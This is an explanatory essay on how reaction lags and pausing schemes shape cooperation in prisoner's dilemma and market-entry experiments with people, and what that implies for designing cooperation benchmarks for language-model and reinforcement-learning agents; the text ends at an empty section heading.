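# What laboratory studies of continuous-time dilemmas imply for testing AI agent cooperation

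## Social dilemmas, clocks and what a cooperation test measures

In a social dilemma, each party gains by defecting, but all are better off if all cooperate than if all defect. Rival firms that could both keep prices high face one, as do fishing crews that draw on the same stock. Economists have studied social dilemmas in the laboratory since the early 1950s, using simple games with cash payoffs. AI researchers now test software agents on the same games because people increasingly let such agents act for them in dealings with others whose goals differ.

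In laboratory studies, people facing the same dilemma with the same payoffs may cooperate nearly all the time or nearly never, depending on how quickly they can react to each other. This is a concern for anyone designing cooperation tests for AI agents.

### Three basic games

The best-known social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma, which Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood devised in 1950. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In *A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012), both players earn 10 if both cooperate and y if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns a "temptation" payoff x and the cooperator earns 0. The values of x and y vary between versions of the game. In the easiest version, x is 14 and y is 4. Each cell below gives the row player's payoff first.

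| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 10, 10 | 0, 14 |
| **Defect** | 14, 0 | 4, 4 |

Defecting earns more whatever the partner does (14 rather than 10 if the partner cooperates, 4 rather than 0 if the partner defects). So two players who each follow their own interest get 4 each, when they could have had 10 each by cooperating. The game remains a prisoner's dilemma for any x between 10 and 20 and any y between 0 and 10.

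The public-goods game extends the problem to groups. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave language models a three-player version in which a contribution costs the contributor 1 point and returns half a point to every player, including the contributor. Each player ends with 1.5 points if everyone contributes and 1 point if nobody does. A player who holds back while the other two contribute ends with 2 points.

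In a shared-resource game, players cooperate by limiting what they take rather than by contributing. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of test environments, includes an orchard game called Commons Harvest. An agent earns a point for each apple it picks, and the chance that an apple grows back depends on how many others remain nearby: 2.5% with three or more, 0.5% with two, 0.1% with one, and zero with none. An agent that picks the last apple in a patch gains one point, but no more apples grow there for anyone.

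### Why repetition can support cooperation

In a single play nobody can answer a defection. Once the same partners meet again, they can. Suppose one player follows a "grim trigger", which means cooperating until the partner defects and then defecting for good. After each round another follows with probability δ. A partner who always cooperates can expect 10/(1 − δ) in total. One who defects straight away gets x once and y in every later round, or x + δy/(1 − δ). Cooperating is the better course when

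δ ≥ (x − 10)/(x − y).

For the payoffs in the table, the threshold is 0.4. In Friedman and Oprea's hardest version, with x at 18 and y at 8, it rises to 0.8.

The threat makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two players who expect each other to defect forever have no reason to change. The threat also fails if both players know which round is the last. Neither can be punished later for defecting in that round, so both should defect. That removes the threat from the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

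### One-shot play, grids and continuous time

So far time has come in rounds. Friedman and Oprea asked what happens when it does not, and compared three ways of running the same 60-second match. (A match is one complete play of a repeated or continuous game with the same partner; economists also say supergame.)

In one-shot play, people could change their choice freely during the minute, but they saw their partner's choice only at the end, and only the final pair of choices counted. On a grid, the experimenters divided the minute into n equal steps. The last choices in each step determined the payoffs for that step, and the players saw each other's choice when the step ended. In continuous time, each player saw every switch almost at once, on software that responded in under 50 milliseconds. Players in this treatment earned a flow payoff, which means money accrued at a rate set by both players'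 current choices. With the payoffs above, a pair that cooperates for half the match and defects for the other half earns 7 each.

The three schemes had the same payoffs and match length, and differed only in how often players could make a choice that counted and see their partner's. One-shot play is a grid with a single step, and Friedman and Oprea consider a grid of more than 300 steps close to continuous. The median mutual cooperation rate, the share of the match during which both players cooperate at once, was about 90% in continuous time for most payoff settings. It was less than half that on an eight-step grid and near zero in one-shot play.

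A little arithmetic shows why the clock might have such force. Write τ for the reaction lag, the time between a partner's change of action and one's own response, as a fraction of the match. Take a partner who cooperates until betrayed and then defects for good. A player who defects gains x − 10 per unit of time while the lag lasts, and loses 10 − y per unit of time from then on. Defecting therefore pays only if the part of the match still to run is shorter than

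τ(x − y)/(10 − y).

With x at 14 and y at 4, a player gains by defecting only in a final stretch 1.67 times as long as the partner's lag. If the partner responds in half a second, that stretch is roughly the last 0.8 seconds of the minute. If the partner needs 7.5 seconds, it is the last 12.5 seconds, which is fifteen times as long even though the payoffs are the same.

Quick reactions also help cartels. Friedman and Oprea cite a computerised fare system from the early 1990s that let airlines change prices quickly and monitor their rivals' prices. The US Department of Justice held that the airlines used it to keep fares high, costing consumers up to $2 billion.

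### Two meanings of "continuous"

The word "continuous" is ambiguous in this literature because it can describe either time or actions, and a study can have one kind without the other. Time is continuous when a player may act at any moment, and actions are continuous when a player can choose any level of cooperation between full cooperation and full defection.

"Continuous" can describe either the timing of a dilemma or the range of actions in it, so "continuous time" and "graded actions" are safer names. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026) had language models play a "Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma". The word refers to time there, since the models could only cooperate or defect. The 60-second match advanced in one-second steps, which makes it a 60-step grid in Friedman and Oprea's terms. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026),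 in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, used a game with ten separate rounds in which a player can contribute 0, 2 or 4 units each time, so cooperation comes in a few coarse degrees.

Behaviour can also be more or less cooperative when no single action is. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) pointed out that cooperation in the real world takes place over many small moves. A dilemma of this sort is an extended social dilemma. In their game Gathering, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam that knocks the other out for a while. No one move counts as defection, so the researchers measured how often an agent fired and set thresholds, treating rare firing as cooperation and frequent firing as defection. A cooperation score from a game like this therefore depends on a judgement about where to set the thresholds.

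### How AI agents play

One of the two kinds of AI agent that take these tests is the language-model agent, a program built around a large language model. The program describes the situation to the model in text and reads an action out of the model's reply. Huynh and colleagues gave six such agents 40 units each and ten rounds to fill a shared pool to 120. If the pool fell short, a catastrophe destroyed everyone's savings with a known probability. In every round, each model received the rules, the full record of past contributions and a request for its next contribution, and a program took the number from the last line of the answer.

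A reinforcement-learning agent acts according to a policy, a rule that turns what it observes into an action, and usually does not converse. It learns the policy by trial and error over many plays, adjusting it towards whatever earned reward. Each play is a series of discrete steps, and at each step the agent observes the state of the game, acts and receives a reward. Leibo and colleagues ran episodes of 1,000 steps, in which the agents valued a reward one step away at 99% of an immediate one. At that rate, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its value. Because the discount applies per step, halving the duration of a step without changing the discount also halves how far ahead the agents look in game time.

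Both kinds of agent usually play in an environment that pauses while the agent selects an action, which *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls the turn-based scheme. With several learners, the software usually collects one action from each before advancing the game, so a model that takes two minutes to answer plays the same match as one that takes two seconds.

The alternative is a live clock, where the game keeps running while an agent decides. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compare the two loops in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*. In the waiting loop, the world moves only after the agent answers. In the real-time loop, it moves at a fixed interval, and the agent does nothing for that step if no answer is ready. If the interval is long enough, the real-time loop becomes the waiting loop. They trained a small language model on waiting versions of the single-player video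 games Frogger and Snake, then ran the games on faster and faster clocks. At the fastest speed, the model lost at least 97% of its reward.

### A score belongs to an agent and a clock

If timing can move people from near-total cooperation to almost none, a cooperation score depends on both the player and the timing scheme. For AI agents, this is partly an inference from the human results, but there is some direct evidence. Nishimoto and colleagues kept the models, payoffs and match length fixed and varied the delay before an action took effect and the other agent learned of it. They told the agents how long the delay was. Mutual cooperation was highest with no delay, fell at 5 and 10 seconds, and partly recovered at 15 and 20. The exact shape of that curve is uncertain, because there were ten matches per delay and every agent's prompt gave it the same highly agreeable personality. The evidence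 that cooperation changed with the delay is stronger.

Clocks can also change which model scores highest. In *GPTNT* (Parekh, McCallum and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents tried to defuse a simulated bomb, with one seeing the bomb and the other holding the manual. On the simplest bombs, the average success rate was 9.5% with the countdown running and 24.4% when it paused for each answer. Gemini 3 Flash led with the clock running, at 14.5%, but with the clock paused it scored 20.9%, far behind Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 39.1% and GPT-5.2 at 38.2%. *RT-Safe* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found a similar change in rankings among eight models steering through a simulated city. The share of trips completed without any safety event fell from 19.8% to 0.7% when the simulation kept running while the models decided. Neither task is a social dilemma, and in both the two modes differed in more than the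 clock (the bomb agents also took turns when the countdown paused, and the city agents got different instructions). These results give good reason to expect that a clock would change rankings of cooperativeness too, but they don't show that it would.

If a designer doesn't choose a timing scheme, the software supplies one. Terry, Black and colleagues (2020), in *PettingZoo*, describe how this goes wrong. Most software for several learning agents treats their moves as simultaneous, but the underlying code usually carries them out one at a time, so it needs a way to settle conflicts. In a widely used version of Clean Up, a public-goods game in which agents must clean a river so that apples will grow, a bug that went unnoticed for a long time settled some of these conflicts unevenly. *Agent Environment Cycle Games* (2020) traces the bug to the agents' beams, where the outcome could depend on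 an agent's place in an internal list.

The tests described above differ greatly in five design choices that determine their timing and setting: how fast agents can react, whether the game waits while they think, how it ends and how often it repeats, what agents see of each other's actions, and how large the group and the set of available actions are.

| Choice | Huynh and colleagues | Tewolde and colleagues, repeated games | Nishimoto and colleagues | Leibo and colleagues, Gathering |
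|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest reaction | Next round, a tenth of the match | Next round, about a fifth of an average match | Next one-second step, plus a delay of 0 to 20 seconds | Next step, a thousandth of the episode |
| Does the game wait? | Yes | Yes | Simulated clock; experimenters set the delay | Yes |
| Ending | Ten rounds, announced | Random; another round follows with probability 0.8 | 60 seconds | 1,000 steps |
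| What agents see | All past contributions, but no running total | The last three rounds | Current actions and changes in the last 15 seconds | A window on the nearby map |
| Group and actions | Six players; contribute 0, 2 or 4 | Two or three players; mostly cooperate or defect | Two players; cooperate or defect | Two players; eight moves, none labelled as cooperation |

An agent in Gathering can respond to an attack within a thousandth of the episode. In Huynh and colleagues' game, a player who stops contributing in the tenth round faces no response from the others, because that round is the last.

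## Choosing how fast agents can react

In the AI tests compared above, the shortest time in which an agent can react ranges from a thousandth of a match to about a fifth of one. Friedman and Oprea's experiment shows how much such differences can affect cooperation between people. They also derived a formula that links cooperation to the reaction lag.

### Players, payoffs and matches

The players were undergraduates at the University of California, Santa Cruz, who had never taken part in a prisoner's dilemma experiment in that laboratory. They switched between two actions, labelled only A and B, by clicking a button or pressing an arrow key. In continuous time, the screen showed the partner's current action, a running graph of both players' actions and earnings, and the time left. A point was worth 5 cents, so a full minute of mutual cooperation earned each player 50 cents.

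Each player played 32 matches of 60 seconds in a session (36 in a follow-up), each with a randomly chosen, anonymous partner, so players could not retaliate for earlier matches or build a reputation. The computer chose each player's starting action at random, so only one pair in four started with both players cooperating. An action stayed in force until the player changed it.

The experiment used four sets of payoffs, which differed in x (what a lone defector earns) and y (what each player earns when both defect). A higher x makes defection more tempting when the other player cooperates, and a higher y makes mutual defection less bad for both players. Each set came up once in every four matches. The researchers ran four sessions in continuous time, four on an eight-step grid and three in one-shot play. Nearly all sessions had ten people, and each person saw only one of the timing schemes.

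Behaviour settled down after about 12 matches. The table gives the median mutual cooperation rate from the 13th match on.

| Payoffs | x | y | Continuous | Eight steps | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14 | 4 | 0.931 | 0.750 | 0.000 |
| Mix-a | 18 | 4 | 0.890 | 0.500 | 0.000 |
| Mix-b | 14 | 8 | 0.905 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Hard | 18 | 8 | 0.811 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| All | | | 0.893 | 0.250 | 0.000 |

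With the hardest payoffs, the median pair went from no mutual cooperation on the eight-step grid to 81% of the match in continuous time.

Few pairs in the eight-step matches were close to the overall median of 0.250. The most common outcome was that the two players never cooperated at the same time, but in about a third of matches they did so for at least three quarters of the match. Results were less split in continuous time, where about two thirds of pairs spent more than 80% of the match in mutual cooperation. A test of AI agents could easily produce the same split as the eight-step matches, and a single average would hide it.

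The payoffs mattered a great deal on the eight-step grid and little in continuous time. Some arithmetic suggests why. Suppose the partner will cooperate until betrayed. On the eight-step grid, a player who defects from the start earns x for an eighth of the match and y for the rest. That comes to 5.25 points with the Easy payoffs, against 10 for cooperating throughout. With the Hard payoffs it comes to 9.25, so refusing to cooperate gives up only 0.75 points, while a player who cooperates for one step with a partner who defects from the outset loses a full point. It's not surprising that people with the Hard payoffs didn't cooperate. With the same payoffs but a lag of only 1% of the match, a player gives up 1.9 points by refusing to cooperate and risks just 0.08 by trying.

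The main result held up when it was retested. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*, repeated 18 experiments from two leading journals, with samples large enough to give at least a 90% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. Eleven of the 18 replicated. From Friedman and Oprea's study, they retested the comparison between continuous time and the eight-step grid. FORRT's page of replication attempts for *American Economic Review* papers lists one replication of the study, which succeeded. The retest did not cover the follow-up sessions with finer and coarser grids, which matter most for the formula.

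### What players did within a match

In continuous time, 95% of the pairs that did not start in mutual cooperation eventually reached it, and the median pair took 2.89 seconds. Usually one player switched to cooperation alone and the other followed about a second later. In one match that Friedman and Oprea plot, the player who risked switching first finished with 9.7 points and the partner with 9.95, so that player lost very little by going first.

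Once a pair was cooperating, it mostly stayed that way. In almost half of all cases (a case is one player in one match), nobody broke off cooperation. In another 30%, cooperation broke off once, typically with two or three seconds left. When someone defected, the partner's median response time was 0.62 seconds, about 1% of the match.

Some players defected mid-match, apparently to test whether their partner was paying attention. Among defections that came before the last ten seconds, the defector was the first to return to cooperation in 82% of cases, which Friedman and Oprea call repentance. In another 16%, the partner forgave the defector by switching back first. The pair stayed in mutual defection in only 1.7% of cases.

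A comparison in the 2009 working-paper version supports the same point. Friedman and Oprea report that spells of mutual cooperation lasted 15 to 20 seconds on average, depending on the payoffs, while spells of mutual defection lasted only 3 to 5 seconds, even though mutual defection is the stable state in the textbook analysis of this game.

About 12% of cases involved three or more breaks. A few players "blitzed", switching to defection and back before the partner could react. Each switch earned a fraction of a cent, and Friedman and Oprea treat most of this as error or relief from boredom. Blitzing could matter more for AI agents, because an agent that reacts much faster than its partner could do it for a whole match. These experiments don't show how the partner would respond, because both players had human reflexes.

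Cooperation did not fall below 75% until five seconds remained, or below 50% until the last second. On the eight-step grid, it began to decline about halfway through the match, and almost nobody was cooperating by the last step.

### Why cooperating to the end costs so little

The earlier calculation of when a player gains by defecting assumed that the partner never defects first. Real partners may plan to defect late in the game, which gives each player a reason to defect before the other. To see how strong that reason is, Friedman and Oprea analyse cutoff strategies, in which a player cooperates as long as the partner does, up to a chosen time, and defects after that.

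Let the match run from time 0 to time 1. The partner has chosen cutoff u, and both players respond to a defection after the same lag τ. The best reply is to defect exactly τ before the partner's cutoff. The player then earns 10 until u − τ and x while the partner is still reacting. From u onwards both defect, and each earns y:

10(u − τ) + xτ + y(1 − u).

Compare a player who intends to cooperate to the end. This player earns 10 until the partner defects at u, then nothing during the player's own reaction lag, then y:

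10u + y(1 − u − τ).

Subtracting the second payoff from the first leaves

(x + y − 10)τ.

This is the most a player can lose by never defecting first. It does not depend on the partner's cutoff u, so it is the same whether the partner defects after ten seconds or after fifty. With x = 18, y = 4 and τ = 0.01, the loss is 0.12 points, or just over half a cent.

Striking too early can cost far more. A player who defects a time z before the partner would have, where z is longer than the lag, falls short of the best reply by

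(10 − y)(z − τ).

A player who defects at the halfway mark against a partner who would have cooperated to the end gives up 2.94 points, about 25 times the loss from excessive patience. On an eight-step grid, where τ is 1/8, an overly patient player can lose 1.5 points and the same early defection loses 2.25, so patience has much less of an advantage. In a match with only two steps, an overly patient player can lose 6 points, and defecting at halfway is the best reply to a partner who plans to cooperate throughout.

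A player who maximizes their payoff exactly would still want the 0.12 points. Friedman and Oprea therefore use an epsilon-equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody could gain more than a small amount, epsilon, by changing their own. They prove that, for any epsilon of at least (x + y − 10)τ, a mixture of cutoffs is an epsilon-equilibrium if each cutoff in it does at least as well as cooperating to the end. This minimum epsilon is smaller when people react faster, so they need to be indifferent only to smaller gains.

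### A predicted cooperation rate

The bound shows that a player loses little by being patient, but it doesn't determine when people will stop cooperating. To work that out, Friedman and Oprea ask how early a player could stop and still do as well as someone who cooperates to the end.

Take a partner who will stop at u, and a player who stops earlier, at s. The early stopper earns x during the partner's lag, whereas a patient player would earn 0 during their own lag, so stopping first is worth xτ. In exchange, the early stopper earns y instead of 10 over the time between s and u. Stopping at s is therefore worthwhile only if the partner's cutoff comes, on average, no more than xτ/(10 − y) later. (This leaves out a small term in τ squared.)

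Now suppose that cutoffs spread evenly between the earliest worthwhile time and the end of the match. The average cutoff then lies halfway between the two, which puts the earliest one at

1 − 2xτ/(10 − y).

Mutual cooperation ends as soon as either player stops, so what counts is the earlier of two cutoffs. For two independent draws from an even spread, the median of the earlier one lies about 29% of the way along the range. The predicted median mutual cooperation rate is then

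1 − √2 · xτ/(10 − y),

or zero if the formula gives a negative number.

The prediction relies on the strong assumptions that everyone starts out cooperating, uses a simple cutoff strategy and has the same reaction lag, and that the cutoffs are uniformly spread. Here is the prediction for x = 18 and y = 4, next to what people did.

| Timing | τ | Earliest cutoff | Predicted median | Observed median |
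|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.958 | 0.890 |
| Eight steps | 1/8 | 0.25 | 0.470 | 0.500 |
| Two steps | 1/2 | none | 0 (formula: −1.12) | close to 0 |

In continuous time, part of the shortfall comes from the start of the match. In the model, pairs cooperate from the first instant, but most real pairs took about three seconds, or 5% of the match, to start cooperating. Cooperation finally ended slightly later than the model predicts, at a median of 97.3% of the way through the match.

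The results are similar for the other payoffs. All four predictions for continuous time are within seven percentage points of the observed medians. On the eight-step grid, the formula correctly predicts zero for both sets with y at 8. Its largest error is for the Easy set on the eight-step grid, where it predicts 0.588 and the median pair reached 0.750.

Friedman and Oprea built this explanation after seeing the results for continuous time and eight steps, so a good fit to those results is weak evidence for it. They then ran three more sessions to test it on new data. All used the x = 18, y = 4 payoffs, with matches of 2, 4, 8, 15, 30 or 60 steps. Every player played each number of steps several times, in rising, falling and random order. Cooperation stayed low with two or four steps. It then rose with the number of steps, and at 60 steps (one per second) it came close to the level in continuous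 time. The medians fell almost linearly as τ grew and stayed close to the formula throughout.

That result is impressive because the formula has no free parameters, since the number of steps fixes τ. But it comes from three sessions with one set of payoffs, and it concerns the median pair. In the working paper, Friedman and Oprea instead fitted a straight line to the averages, which falls from 57% cooperation as the lag approaches zero to about 7% when the lag is half the match. The averages include pairs that never start cooperating, so they should not be compared with the formula.

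An older experiment fits the formula badly and shows that a short lag doesn't guarantee cooperation. Friedman and Oprea mention that in 1976 Anatol Rapoport and two colleagues had pairs play 300 rounds with payoffs equivalent to x = 15 and y = 5. By the formula, a lag of one round in 300 should allow mutual cooperation for almost 99% of the match. Individual players cooperated only about 55% of the time, so mutual cooperation can't have been more frequent than that. Those players had one long match and no chance to start again with someone new, whereas the players in Santa Cruz had a dozen practice matches before the data in the table begin. This difference in experience may explain the lower cooperation, though the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

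### Other theories of the same game

Before the experiment, theorists had given three incompatible answers about what should happen when two people play a prisoner's dilemma in continuous time for a fixed period.

If the match is treated as a series of 1/τ rounds, the backward reasoning described earlier predicts that both players will defect from start to finish, however fine the grid. This prediction is right for one-shot play and the coarsest grids but badly wrong for continuous time. The reasoning also implies that x and y have no effect, but they had large effects on the eight-step grid.

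Still, the backward argument has some influence on how people play. Friedman and Oprea cite several experiments in which people repeatedly played ten-round games with new partners. Most people cooperated at first, but cooperation began to fall around the fifth round and had nearly ended after the eighth. John Nash, who first pointed out the backward argument for this game, did not expect people to follow it fully. For a game of 100 rounds, he predicted play close to a grim trigger, with "a little flurry of aggressiveness at the end".

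The bound derived above adapts a 1986 result by Roy Radner, who avoided the backward argument by allowing players in a game of T rounds to ignore small gains. Cooperating until the round before last then comes within epsilon of the best reply to any cutoff the partner might choose, provided epsilon exceeds (x + y − 10)/T. This is the earlier expression with one round in place of the reaction lag. For 60 rounds and the x = 18, y = 4 payoffs, it equals 0.2 points.

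Simon and Stinchcombe (1989), in *Extensive Form Games in Continuous Time*, remove the last round by treating continuous time as an infinitely fine grid. They define the outcome of the continuous game as the limit of the outcomes on finer and finer grids. In that limit, the backward argument cannot start because no moment comes immediately before the end.

Removing the backward argument does not by itself single out cooperation, so Simon and Stinchcombe also rule out weakly dominated strategies, which never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse. Repeatedly eliminating these strategies leaves full cooperation throughout as the only equilibrium outcome for games like the prisoner's dilemma.

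Simon and Stinchcombe's theory is closely related to Radner's. They prove that, under weak conditions, any perfect equilibrium of the continuous game has an epsilon-equilibrium close to it on every sufficiently fine grid. ("Perfect" means that the strategies remain an equilibrium from any point in the game onwards.) In 2009, Friedman and Oprea concluded that the data supported Simon and Stinchcombe's model. The published version of their paper relies more on Radner's theory, which makes sense given the follow-up sessions. Simon and Stinchcombe's theory describes the limit, where there is no reaction lag, so it can't explain the steady fall in cooperation as the lag grows or the scramble in the last three seconds.

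Bergin and Macleod (1993), in *Continuous Time Repeated Games*, approached the limit differently and got a much less specific answer. In their model, as Friedman and Oprea describe it, a player who has just acted cannot reverse the action for a short time, and that time then shrinks towards zero. The result is a folk theorem, economists' name for a proof that almost anything can be an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, nearly any pattern of play that gives each player an average of at least y can be an equilibrium, including patterns with 90% cooperation and patterns with none.

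Such a theory is consistent with any cooperation rate this experiment could have produced, so it gives a test designer no number to check. It is still useful because it implies that two players who each expect the other to defect could keep defecting however fast they can react. People in the laboratory escaped this because trying to cooperate risked so little. With y at 4 and a lag of 1% of the match, a player who switches to cooperation and sees no cooperation in return can switch back having lost about 0.04 points. We can't tell from the theory whether AI agents would make such attempts.

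The effect of the payoffs also has a rival explanation. David Kreps and colleagues proposed in 1982 that players cooperate in finite games partly because they aren't certain what kind of partner they face. Their model also predicts less cooperation when x or y rises, as do most models that include noise or error. The pattern across payoffs on the eight-step grid therefore doesn't distinguish these explanations from the epsilon-equilibrium. The follow-up sessions are better evidence because the formula gave specific values for each grid in advance.

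Friedman and Oprea acknowledge that many other epsilon-equilibria exist for this game and that theirs is not the definitive analysis. They considered only cutoff strategies, and only certain mixtures of cutoffs, because people seemed to play that way. They didn't derive either restriction from a deeper principle.

The choice of mixture matters because it builds in some optimism about partners. If players expect most partners to stop early, the model unravels to immediate defection. By the derivation above, defecting at once beats cooperating to the end roughly when the partner's average cutoff comes before xτ/(10 − y). With x at 18 and y at 4, that threshold is 1.8 seconds into the minute when the lag is 0.01, and 22.5 seconds on an eight-step grid. Cooperation therefore survives almost any expectation about the partner in continuous time, but moderate pessimism is enough to end it on the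 coarse grid.

The size of epsilon is another weakness of the theory. On the eight-step grid, the bound is 1.5 points out of a possible 10, which is hard to describe as a gain too small to notice. Friedman and Oprea point out that the actual shortfall is often well below the bound, but the theory is more convincing when reactions are fast.

### Setting the lag in a test

Test designers should fix τ, report it, and repeat the test at several values of τ while keeping the match length and total stakes the same. The payoff arithmetic behind this rule applies to any player, human or not, but the claim that AI agents will respond to the lag as people did is an inference.

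Researchers should state the lag as a fraction of the match, because a one-second delay matters far more in a three-second game than in an hour-long one. The lag depends on both the shortest reaction time the environment permits and the time the agent takes to respond. In the continuous sessions, human reflexes rather than the software accounted for nearly all of the 0.62 seconds. If a game waits for every player to move, the minimum lag is one step, but if it doesn't wait, the agent's thinking time also counts, as the next section discusses. Reporting both the permitted minimum and the observed median response time would let others work out which was limiting cooperation.

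The formula can help researchers choose values. Setting its predicted median to zero and solving for τ gives (10 − y)/(√2 · x), the lag at which the median pair should no longer cooperate.

| x | y | Lag at which the prediction reaches zero | In a 60-second match | Fewest steps with a prediction above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 0.30 | 18.2 seconds | 4 |
| 18 | 4 | 0.24 | 14.1 seconds | 5 |
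| 14 | 8 | 0.10 | 6.1 seconds | 10 |
| 18 | 8 | 0.079 | 4.7 seconds | 13 |

A good set of lags would include values on both sides of that point, because a test at a single lag can easily be uninformative. With the hardest payoffs and ten rounds, the formula gives zero cooperation for people who cooperate for 81% of the match in continuous time. If AI agents behave similarly, a designer who tested only ten rounds would conclude that they don't cooperate, and one who tested only a very fine grid might conclude that they nearly always do. These thresholds can guide the choice of lags but shouldn't serve as a pass mark, since Friedman and Oprea tried only the x = 18, y = 4 payoffs on more than one grid.

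A test that varies the number of steps in a match should keep the total stakes constant. Friedman and Oprea averaged the payoffs over the steps, so a fully cooperative match was worth 10 points however many steps it had. If each step paid the full amount instead, a 60-step match would be worth seven and a half times as much as an eight-step one, and a change in cooperation could come from the higher stakes. For reinforcement-learning agents, the discount factor also needs rescaling so that a reward half a match away carries the same weight at every setting. For language-model agents, more steps usually mean a longer record of past moves to read, which a designer can limit by showing the same span of game time at every setting. How the match ends and how clearly agents see each other's moves should also stay fixed, because either can change cooperation by itself.

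Among the AI experiments described so far, Nishimoto and colleagues' study of communication delays comes closest to following this rule. Their delays increased the lag from about a sixtieth of the match to roughly a third. Cooperation partly recovered at the longest delays. This recovery could be chance, and it doesn't appear in the human data or in the formula, where a longer lag never helps.

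## Choosing whether the game waits while an agent thinks

A language model may need ten seconds to answer, and most test software pauses the game until it does. This removes thinking time from the reaction lag, but the lag still depends on when the game pauses and who may act during the pause. In an experiment with people, two ways of pausing the game led to opposite behaviour.

### A game in which waiting is cooperation

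In Calford and Oprea's *Continuity, Inertia, and Strategic Uncertainty* (2017), pairs of people decided when to enter a market. Each player could enter once in a 60-second match and could not withdraw. Two players who enter together earn 20 points each at the start of the match, 36 each at 24 seconds (40% of the way through), and less after that, so both gain by waiting until the 40% mark. But a player who enters first earns more and leaves the other with less, and the gap grows until the second player enters. In an example from the instructions, printed in *Supplement to “Continuity, Inertia, and Strategic Uncertainty”* (2017), one player enters at 10 seconds and earns 45 points, and the other enters at 14 seconds and earns 26. Each would have earned about 31 if they had entered together at 10 seconds. The game is an extended social dilemma in which players cooperate by waiting and defect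 by entering early.

The experiment compared three timing schemes, including a grid of 15 four-second steps and ordinary continuous time, in which players took about half a second to react to each other.

The third scheme added a time freeze, which stopped the game clock for five seconds when one player entered. If the other player pressed the key during the freeze, the software treated the two entries as simultaneous. Five seconds is ten times the usual human reaction time, so players could respond with no delay in game time.

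Calford's doctoral thesis (2016) contains an earlier, more detailed version of the study. The 274 participants, students at the University of British Columbia, each played 30 matches with randomly chosen partners. Some played matches of 10 and 280 seconds without the freeze. Their reaction times stayed the same, but a half-second reaction takes up 5% of a 10-second match and only 0.2% of a 280-second one.

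| Timing scheme | Reaction lag, share of match | Median entry, share of match |
|---|---|---|
| 15-step grid | 6.7% (one step) | 0% |
| 10 seconds, no freeze | 5% | 2.2% |
| 60 seconds, no freeze | 0.8% | 18.8% |
| 280 seconds, no freeze | 0.2% | 32.5% |
| 60 seconds, with freeze | 0% | 39.2% |

Calford's blog post *Continuous vs. Discrete Time* rounds the last four medians to 0%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The continuous-time medians are estimates of when players intended to enter, because once one player enters, nobody can observe how long the other would have waited.

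The cleanest comparison is between the two 60-second versions in continuous time, which differ only in the freeze. The freeze removed a lag of half a second and roughly doubled how long people waited before entering. Changing the length of the match also changes the lag relative to the match, but this comparison is less clean because people in a 10-second match have less time to think. Still, haste can't fully explain early entry, because players on the grid had four seconds for each step and nearly all of them entered in the first step.

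### Why a shorter lag made people wait

In standard theory, both players should enter immediately on any grid, and also in continuous time if there is any lag, because each gains by entering slightly before the other. With no lag, that gain disappears because the partner can match an entry at the same instant. Entering together at any time up to the 40% mark is then an equilibrium, and Simon and Stinchcombe's method of eliminating weakly dominated strategies leaves only entry at the 40% mark. People's behaviour with the freeze fits that prediction closely. Without the freeze, standard theory predicts behaviour well in the 10-second match but poorly in the longer ones, where people waited even though they could lose by doing so.

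Calford and Oprea attribute this gradual change to strategic uncertainty, meaning that players don't know what their partner will do. A player who must either enter now or wait for the 40% mark does better by waiting only if the partner is likely enough to wait too. Calford calculates how likely that has to be. With the freeze, any chance is enough, because a player who reacts during the pause loses nothing by being second. In the 10-second match, even a very high chance is too low. The required probability passes one half after 19.8% of the 60-second match and 30.8% of the 280-second match, close to the median entries at 18.8% and 32.5%.

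A more explicit version of the account assumes that people choose the action whose worst possible regret is smallest. Players may regret entering early if the partner would have waited for the peak, or regret waiting if the partner enters just before they do. The regret from waiting shrinks as the lag shrinks, so minimising the worst regret then means waiting longer. This rule fitted the medians better than two other rules for choosing under uncertainty.

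The same rule gives a simple answer for the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a player plans to stop cooperating at time s, in a match that runs from 0 to 1. If the partner would have cooperated to the end, stopping at s gives up (10 − y)(1 − s − τ) compared with the best reply. If the partner defects just before s, the player loses (x + y − 10)τ. The worse of these two regrets is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

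s = 1 − xτ/(10 − y).

With x at 18, y at 4 and a lag of half a second, the expression gives 58.5 seconds into a 60-second match. In Friedman and Oprea's experiment, mutual cooperation with these payoffs ended at a median of 58.4 seconds. Calford's own predictions for their four sets of payoffs agree with the expression to within a tenth of a second. The expression is also the average cutoff in Friedman and Oprea's model, so it is hard to tell the two explanations apart with this kind of data.

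Calford and Oprea chose the regret rule after seeing their main results, which weakens the evidence for it. But the rule also predicts the results of two further versions of the entry game, in which they cut a lone entrant's profit rate from 4 to 1.4. Median entry on the grid moved from the start of the match to about 20% of the way through, while median entry with the freeze stayed near 40%. In Friedman and Oprea's experiment, payoffs also affected behavior mainly on the grid.

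Practice removed little of the uncertainty. A player who always enters at 20% never finds out whether partners would have waited until 40%, and so learns little about the regret that matters most, even over 30 matches. AI agents that learn only from their own past matches would have the same gap in their evidence. Two copies of one model might be less uncertain about each other than two strangers are, and the lag might then affect them less, but this is speculation.

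### Three clocks for AI tests

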